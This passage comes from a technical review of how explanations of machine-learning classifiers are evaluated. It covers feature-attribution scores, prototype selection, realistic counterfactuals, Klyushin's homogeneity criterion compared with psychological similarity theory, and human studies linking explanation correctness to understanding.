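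Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten tabular, text and image datasets. The deletion score is the model's average probability for its original answer as random values replace the features, starting with the most important, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same average as the features are restored in the same order, so higher is better. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
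|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| LINEX | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| SLISE | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MAPLE | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Random order | 0.57 | 0.58 |

DFAX's lead is large, and it was also the fastest method on the three datasets used for timing. Another test, on 527 cells from breast tumours, kept each cell's 157 most important genes and replaced the other 157 with random values. The classifier's answer stayed the same for 95.6% of cells with DFAX and 79.5% with DLIME, a more stable version of LIME.

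However, filling features with random values creates the artificial inputs that Li and Ting's definition excludes. They reply that the definition restricts how one builds an explanation, not how one tests it. That is consistent, but if the model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant, a good deletion score is weak evidence for an explanation. SHAP's insertion score is also lower than that of a random order, but this may be due to the test as much as to SHAP.

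The kernel's width matters a great deal. Li and Ting tuned it on the deletion and insertion scores, using separate validation cases, and tuned the competing methods in the same way. The best width ranged from 0.007 to 22 standard deviations. At the narrow end of this range, DFAX counts nearly exact matches, while at the wide end it depends on little more than the mean and variance of each class.

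DFAX uses one feature at a time, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions, but it cannot detect interactions. Suppose a model predicts cancer when nuclei are either large or dark but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Half the patients in each predicted class then have large nuclei and half have dark ones, so both features get an attribution of zero, even though they are the only features the model uses.

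DFAX can also credit a feature that the model ignores. If the model uses only nuclear area, and perimeter rises and falls with area, the two get similar attributions. DFAX needs only a list of the model's predictions, which Li and Ting count as an advantage. But this means that DFAX, like Klyushin's criterion, can't distinguish two models with the same predictions. It describes what is distinctive about a predicted class but doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

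### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a typical example that helps to summarize a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), choose a given number of prototypes to minimize the MMD between the prototypes and the full data. Their method, MMD-critic, adds one prototype at a time, always the one that lowers the MMD most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

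They also show criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly. To find them, they use the witness function,

*w*(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to the data) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes),

and pick cases where it is far from zero in either direction, with an extra term that favours variety.

Using both directions can have the odd result that a criticism exactly matches a prototype. Suppose six patients have a value of 0, three have 4 and one has 8. With the first Gaussian kernel, the best two prototypes are a patient at 0 and a patient at 4. The witness function is 0.10 at 0, −0.20 at 4 and 0.10 at 8. The first criticism is therefore another patient at 4 instead of the patient at 8, who resembles neither prototype. The function is negative at 4 because the prototype there makes up half the summary, but only three of the ten patients have that value.

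Weighting the prototypes would fix this. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight and allows a wider range of kernels. In the example, the best weights are about 0.6 and 0.3, which leave the witness function near zero everywhere except at 8.

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue against weighted prototypes in *UniPROT* because people find them hard to interpret and minority classes tend to get low weights. They instead minimize a Wasserstein distance with equal weights, and report better representation of minority classes on standard benchmarks. Equal weights don't guarantee better representation, though. With three equally weighted prototypes for the ten patients, the closest match to the data is two patients at 0 and one at 4, with a distance of 0.67. Choosing one patient from each group gives a distance of 2, so the method would leave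 out the rarest patient. With unequal weights, one prototype from each group would match the data perfectly.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a pilot study in which people saw an animal and assigned it to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. But the study had only four participants, as Jitkrittum (2017) notes in slides on the paper. One reviewer points out in NIPS's published reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

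Participants predicted an animal's true group rather than a classifier's answer, so the study measured what they learned about the data. Conclusions drawn from the examples are also limited to the data. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), MMD-critic's criticisms for aeroplane photographs include planes on a white background or with an unusual shape. These criticisms are good evidence that most planes in the dataset are in the sky, but they don't show whether a classifier relies on the sky. Changing the background could test that.

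For photographs, the choice of features matters as much as the choice of kernel. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo compared handwritten digits by their pixels but represented each photograph of a dog by 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. Jitkrittum suggests measuring how much the network's features affect the results. If the features barely reflect a dog's costume, for example, MMD-critic is unlikely to select dogs in costumes as criticisms.

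### Realistic counterfactuals

A counterfactual should be close to the original input, but the closest one may be unlike any real case. *CounterFlow* (2026) points out that the usual search finds adversarial examples, inputs that barely differ from the original yet change the model's output. Researchers therefore also score a counterfactual by its resemblance to real members of the target class, using several measures that can give conflicting results.

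*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) measures the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real case in its class that the model classifies correctly, and compares it with that case's distance to its own nearest neighbour. If the distances are 2 and 1, the counterfactual is twice as isolated as the real case. This comparison works for a class with several separate groups, but one mislabelled or very unusual case can make a bad counterfactual look realistic.

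*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) reports the average distance from a counterfactual to all members of the target class, where lower is better. This measure favours the middle of a class even if no members are there. If the members are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the empty centre has an average distance of 1, while each real member has an average of 1.21.

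*Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) requires the counterfactual's density to exceed a threshold. With many features, a counterfactual can have high density and still be unrealistic. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the density is highest at the average person, but real people are about 32 units from that point. A counterfactual at the average would pass any threshold that real people pass, even though it resembles none of them.

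Other studies score a whole set of counterfactuals by its MMD from the target class. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does this to measure plausibility and treats faithfulness separately. A low MMD requires the set to match the distribution of the entire class, which conflicts with keeping each counterfactual close to its original. For example, patients just outside the "healthy" class should get counterfactuals just inside it, and these won't be a representative sample of healthy people even if each one is realistic.

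*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports better MMD scores for its own method than for a competing one on two datasets, although the competing method's counterfactuals were real training cases from the target class. The paper presents this as a strong result, but a score that ranks real cases below generated ones may not measure realism. The paper also warns against counting only counterfactuals that change the model's answer, because this favours methods that succeed only in easy cases.

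One can compare outputs instead of inputs. DFKI's *Output Similarity* page describes a score that requires the model's output for a counterfactual to be within a small distance of its output for at least one real member of the target class. An adversarial example can easily pass, because if the model gives it a 97% probability of "healthy", it probably gives some real healthy patient nearly the same probability. Comparing a network's internal features is stricter, but if they come from the model being explained, an input that fools the model may also have features like those of real class members.

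Greater realism can make an explanation more misleading. If a classifier uses nuclear area and ignores perimeter, the closest counterfactual changes only the area. A realistic one must also change the perimeter, because smaller nuclei have shorter outlines, and a patient may conclude that both mattered. Testing each change separately would show which one was responsible, whereas running the model on both together only confirms that the combination alters the diagnosis.

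Distances between distributions can measure faithfulness when they compare predictions. *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) measures how close a simple model's predictions are to those of the original. Such a comparison has to match the two models' predictions case by case. If one model gives two patients risks of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled predictions are identical even though the models disagree about both patients.

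### Comparing explanations between populations

A hospital might want to know whether its classifier uses features in the same way for this year's patients as it did for last year's. It could compute a feature attribution for every patient and run a two-sample test on the two sets of attributions. The hospital would measure the difference with the MMD and get a *p*-value by shuffling patients between the years, as one can for the p-statistic. A test is better if it detects more real changes at the same false-positive rate, and with hundreds of features this one may detect very few unless the hospital chooses the kernel well.

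If the model and the explanation method are fixed, and the method isn't random, attributions can change only if the patients' features do. Testing attributions has the advantage that it can filter out irrelevant changes. For the model *f* = 3*x*₁, Gradient × Input gives (3*x*₁, 0), so changes in *x*₁ affect the test but changes in *x*₂ don't. The plain gradient is (3, 0) for every patient, so it can't reveal any change. The explanation method therefore affects what the test can detect, as does the kernel.

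The hospital also can't tell from a significant result what changed. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) addresses this problem for data. It treats distinguishing the old distribution from the new one as a classification problem, then uses counterfactuals to show how a case from one period would have to change to look like a case from the other. The same approach could work for attributions.

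A result that isn't significant can be falsely reassuring, even with plenty of data. Suppose a new form of cancer leaves cheek cells looking healthy. The patients' features, the model's predictions and the attributions could all have the same distributions as last year, even though more of the predictions are wrong. Detecting these errors would require the patients' true diagnoses.

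## How statistical and psychological similarity differ as measures of quality

Klyushin's criterion and the theory of Yang and colleagues both define explanation quality by similarity, but the first measures a property of the data, while the second depends on the person reading the explanation. For example, with enough patients, a two-sample test can detect a change in attributions that no doctor would notice.

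| | Klyushin | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Things compared | Samples of measurements from two objects | A saliency map and the average map people draw for a label |
| Space | The order of the values on one feature | Pixels, standing in for a psychological space |
| Symmetric | No, unless one averages both directions | Yes |
| Source of the data | Patients' cells, with doctors' diagnoses | Participants' predictions and drawings |
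| Prediction | Samples match within a class and differ between classes | The share of people who choose each label after seeing the map |
| Evidence against it | A mismatch counts against the system, not the criterion | People's answers don't move towards the label with the closer drawing |

It is odd that the psychological theory has the symmetric measure, since people's own judgements of similarity are often asymmetric.

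The last row matters more. If two patients in the same class have different distributions, Klyushin would conclude that the system isn't explainable and keep his definition. To test whether the definition identifies good explanations, someone would have to compare it with a separate outcome, such as how many wrong diagnoses doctors catch. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts such an outcome, so an experiment can show that the theory is wrong.

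### From psychological distance to homogeneity

Klyushin says his approach builds on Shepard's law. He treats the compactness postulate as the law's counterpart in pattern recognition, with a space of measured features in place of psychological space. He then replaces closeness in that space with homogeneity.

The analogy is partly right. In Shepard's derivation, an animal that has found an edible plant has to judge whether a second plant belongs to the same natural kind, which is close to asking whether two samples have the same source. But the law describes the animal's guess, not whether the plants are in fact homogeneous. An edible mushroom and its poisonous double might give very different chemical samples, yet someone who has safely eaten the first may well eat the second. Shepard's law would help to explain why they made this mistake, while a two-sample test could only show that it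 was a mistake.

The p-statistic also doesn't keep the shape of Shepard's curve, which continues to fall as distance grows. The p-statistic uses only the order of the values, so it stops falling once two samples no longer overlap. Suppose the 40 nuclei in one scrape have areas between 100 and 110. The p-statistic is 0.32 whether the 40 nuclei in another scrape have areas between 111 and 120 or between 1,000 and 1,100, although a doctor would find the second case far stranger.

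Measurements of the objects can't provide the law's psychological space either. In the spaces that Marjieh and colleagues fitted to people's judgements, fruits are arranged by colour, and vegetables partly by whether they grow above or below ground. Colour is visible in the photographs, but people need prior knowledge to tell where a vegetable grows.

The 2022 theory compares two maps of the same photograph, and its probability concerns what a person will say about a classifier. Klyushin summarizes this probability as that of recognizing a new object similar to a learned one, which obscures the difference between statistical and psychological similarity.

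### The objection to priors

Klyushin objects that the theory needs the prior probability of each class, "which must be given by experts". He says the drawings come from experts too, so the method is "local and subjective" and only as good as the experts involved.

This criticism doesn't apply to the 2022 experiment, though it would be fair for a diagnostic program whose designers had guessed how common each disease was. The experiment's priors came from 41 ordinary participants who predicted the classifier's answers from the photographs alone. These priors describe what people expect the classifier to answer, not how often toasters or quills occur, so participants needed no expertise to supply them. The theory requires people's actual expectations, even if those are badly wrong.

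Accurate priors would make the theory worse, because it has to predict the answers of participants, who know less about the classifier than an expert does. In the earlier example, 30% of people expected "quill" before seeing the map, and the theory predicted that 76% would answer "quill" afterwards. The classifier got 59 of the 89 photographs wrong. If the photograph shows a toaster, an expert who knew this error rate might set the prior for "quill" at 0.66, which would raise the predicted share to 94%.

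The word "subjective" can mean that a study measures people's views or that its result depends on the researcher's opinion. An opinion poll is subjective only in the first sense. Yang and colleagues likewise measured what people expected and drew, and others could repeat the measurements. Yang's team had to make some choices, such as whom to exclude, but Klyushin's test depends on choices too.

The method's measurements apply only to the people and images they were collected for, so new groups and new images need new measurements. Radiologists would expect different answers from a classifier than patients would, and would draw different regions, so a hospital would have to measure both groups. Small groups also give imprecise priors. If 30% of 41 people choose "quill", the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and moving the prior by that much changes the predicted 76% to 69% or 81%.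 A small group can also miss a rare answer entirely. If 5% of people would choose a label, there is a 12% chance that none of the 41 does. Unless the researchers adjust the resulting prior of zero, the prediction for that label stays at zero whatever the map shows.

Fitting a full psychological space takes even more work. The similarity ratings alone took 71,400 judgements for each set of 120 photographs that Marjieh and colleagues used, or ten for each of 7,140 pairs. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would need about five million. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to approximate human similarity with less effort. A formula fitted to people's judgements would be a reasonable compromise between the two approaches, since a computer could apply it to new images and its accuracy would still be judged against people's answers. But it would have to be fitted to what people infer from the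 pictures, not just to how alike they rate them.

Klyushin's own method is also local, since its reference patients come from particular clinics. In his 2026 paper, Klyushin claims more broadly that Bayesian classifiers only compare probabilities and don't estimate them. But dividing each label's score by the sum of the scores for all labels does give a probability, if the list of labels is complete.

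### Wolves in snow

The background of a photograph, like the uneven staining in the earlier example, can let a system pass Klyushin's criterion for the wrong reason. In a well-known case, a classifier called a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this case.

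Suppose the coats of wolves and huskies have the same distribution of brightness, but every wolf in the data stands in snow and every husky on grass. If we represent each photograph by a sample of its pixels' brightness, the samples from two wolf photographs are homogeneous, but those from a wolf photograph and a husky photograph are not. Both postulates hold, although the classes differ only in their backgrounds. A photograph near the centre of the wolf group would also count as a typical wolf.

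A user who learns this may reasonably think that the classifier recognizes wolves. On photographs like those in the data, this belief always leads the user to predict the classifier's output correctly. It fails for a husky in snow, which the user expects the classifier to call a husky. If one new photograph in five shows a husky in snow and the rest resemble the old ones, user fidelity falls from 100% to 80%, and the user's wrong predictions are all on photographs that the classifier gets wrong. So user fidelity can also fail to reveal the artefact if researchers test people only on familiar kinds of photographs.

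Under Yang and colleagues' theory, even a faithful saliency map might not help. People would probably draw around the animal to justify either label, so a saliency map that highlights the snow would resemble neither drawing and would leave their first guess unchanged.

Some readers probably do more than compare the map with a drawing of their own. Broniatowski mentions preliminary experiments suggesting that a small group of people trained in data science, who knew about spurious correlations, could use such maps to work out what was wrong.

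### A convincing map of the wrong thing

A false map can also lead to better predictions than a true one. Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a feather pen on a wooden desk. The classifier labels the image "quill" because of the desk, since most quills in its training data lay on desks. An explanation method wrongly highlights the feather, yet a viewer could predict the label "quill" more easily from this map than from a true one highlighting the desk.

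People asked to justify "quill" would mark the feather, as the false map does. Suppose the false map has a similarity of 0.9 to their drawing for "quill" and 0.1 to their drawing for "toaster". If λ = 5 and 30% of people expect "quill" beforehand, the theory predicts that 96% will answer "quill" after seeing the map. A faithful map, which marks the desk, might have a similarity of 0.2 to both drawings, which would leave the share at 30%. The false map would therefore score more than three times as high on user fidelity as the faithful one.

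Someone who believes the map will expect the classifier to label a new photograph of a feather on a steel counter "quill", but the classifier may well give a different label. Klyushin's criterion wouldn't detect this error because it doesn't use the map. Replacing the desk while keeping the feather would show what the classifier relies on. Asking people to predict the classifier's labels for such altered photographs would then show whether the map had misled them.

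### Mechanism and meaning

The person fooled by the map of the feather misunderstands how the classifier works, but even someone who understands it can be unsure what to do in response. Broniatowski therefore separates explanation, which describes the mechanism behind an output, from interpretation, which relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. Most of the literature uses "explanation" more broadly. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

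The distinction is based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information at several levels of detail at once, from the exact words or numbers (the "verbatim" level) to the essential meaning (the "gist"), and prefer to decide using the least detailed level that still distinguishes their options. For example, suppose two classifiers sort items into two equally common classes with accuracies of 26.7% and 52.4%. Judged by the numbers alone, the second is better. An expert sees that the second is hardly better than a coin toss, while the first would be right 73.3% of the time if its answers were reversed.

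In Broniatowski's medical example, a program estimates a 5% to 10% probability of a bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the patient's symptoms and the weight the program gives each one. An interpretation would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. A doctor who understands this might still prescribe them to an unusually vulnerable patient.

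Klyushin calls this analysis excellent, and his appeal to typicality fits part of it, since "a typical case" is a simple category. But a patient who learns only that her cells are typical of cancer doesn't know how the classifier reached its answer or what she should do. Klyushin concludes that algorithms satisfying his postulates are both interpretable and explainable. By Broniatowski's definitions, satisfying the postulates is not enough to make an algorithm either one, and high user fidelity is not enough for interpretation.

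Klyushin and Broniatowski also disagree about whether one measure can suit everyone. People differ in their skill with numbers and in how willing they are to think hard about a problem. Broniatowski infers that no single measure of interpretability or explainability applies to everyone, though one might be defined for the mix of skills and traits in a particular audience. On this view, a measure must be local, which Klyushin treats as a defect. A criterion that produces the same result for doctors and patients can't measure something that differs between them. The 2022 theory can account for the audience because the prior, the drawings and λ can all be measured separately for each group.

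Fuzzy-trace theory also poses a problem for the 2022 theory. If people remember only that the classifier "used the feather", they should respond similarly to maps that mark different parts of the feather, even when the cosine similarity between the map and their drawing changes. Showing people such maps would test whether their answers depend on the pixels or the gist.

Most of the evidence for fuzzy-trace theory comes from decisions about texts, numbers and medical risks, so its application to machine learning needs direct tests. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that had not yet been piloted. Medical students and doctors would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics in eight imaginary cases. Six groups would each learn about one of two models, a logistic regression or a decision tree, through a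 verbatim description, a gist from computer science or a clinical gist. A seventh group would see no model. The researchers expect that the gist participants accept will predict their decisions, and that the model's output will matter less once they have accounted for that gist.

They expect people to agree more often with a model that is interpretable and explainable, but also expect people who don't grasp the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. Agreement, one of their measures, could therefore reflect either understanding or a lack of it. The cases should help distinguish these possibilities because they vary what the guideline, a doctor's gist and the model each recommend.

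### Whether scores track understanding

Nobody seems to have measured both Klyushin's criterion and people's understanding for the same system. The nearest evidence is about scores for saliency maps, and most of these scores measure faithfulness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the nearest training examples, and on the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the AI alone.

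Joint performance differs from understanding the model, and people may have recognized many of the objects without help. But studies that measured other outcomes also found weak links. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model, and for some datasets the relationship was negative. The same paper reports that Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods using automatic scores, objective tasks and people's own ratings, and that the best method depended on which kind of evaluation they used.

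Faithfulness scores may correlate weakly with understanding partly because the scores are unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that common measures of faithfulness can be statistically unreliable, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. If the true correlation with understanding is 0.6, but the score has a reliability of 0.5 and the test of understanding has a reliability of 0.8, the expected measured correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. Faithfulness could therefore matter a good deal to understanding even if the measured correlation is weak.

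A strong correlation between similarity and rated quality can also mislead. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated the faithfulness of explanations from SHAP and LIME, and their ratings rose with three similarity-based measures of stability: cosine, Spearman correlation and top-*k* overlap. The paper cautions that this may partly reflect SHAP's higher scores for both stability and faithfulness. If every SHAP explanation scored 0.9 for stability and 4 for faithfulness, and every LIME explanation scored 0.6 and 3, the correlation would be perfect, but it wouldn't show that more stable explanations from the same method are more faithful. The ratings also came from language models, so they don't measure what people understood.

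Asking people for their opinion wouldn't solve this. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a study in which explanations gave users an illusion of understanding, and users rated their understanding lower after a test of what they had learned. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, notes that people can rate one explanation method above another yet perform worse with it.

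*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids several of these problems by controlling the score directly. The researchers generated 200-point curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI answered "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. Participants saw a heat map laid over each curve. Depending on the participant's group, it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the hidden feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

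| Overlap with the true feature | People | Average user fidelity | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The overlap measures how similar the explanation is to the truth, which is a better measure than researchers can usually get. It affected people's understanding, but unevenly. Even at 70% overlap, people who saw the maps did little better than guessing, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Based on the published averages and spreads, the overlap accounts for an estimated 13% of the variation in people's results, or roughly a fifth after allowing for luck over 20 predictions.

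Even with perfect maps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. This is likely because a heat map shows where the AI found its evidence but not what it found there, a limitation that *How explainable AI affects human performance* also points out. Participants had to discover for themselves that the shape of the highlighted stretch mattered. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern afterwards, so a person can have high user fidelity without being able to state the rule.

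Within each group, map quality was the same in practice and in the test, so the experiment can't separate its effect on learning the rule from its effect on applying it. Someone who had learned from perfect maps that peaks mean "A" could probably still recognize a peak when the map covered only 70% of it. If so, a developer might need very accurate explanations while people are learning how a system works, but could tolerate less accurate ones later.
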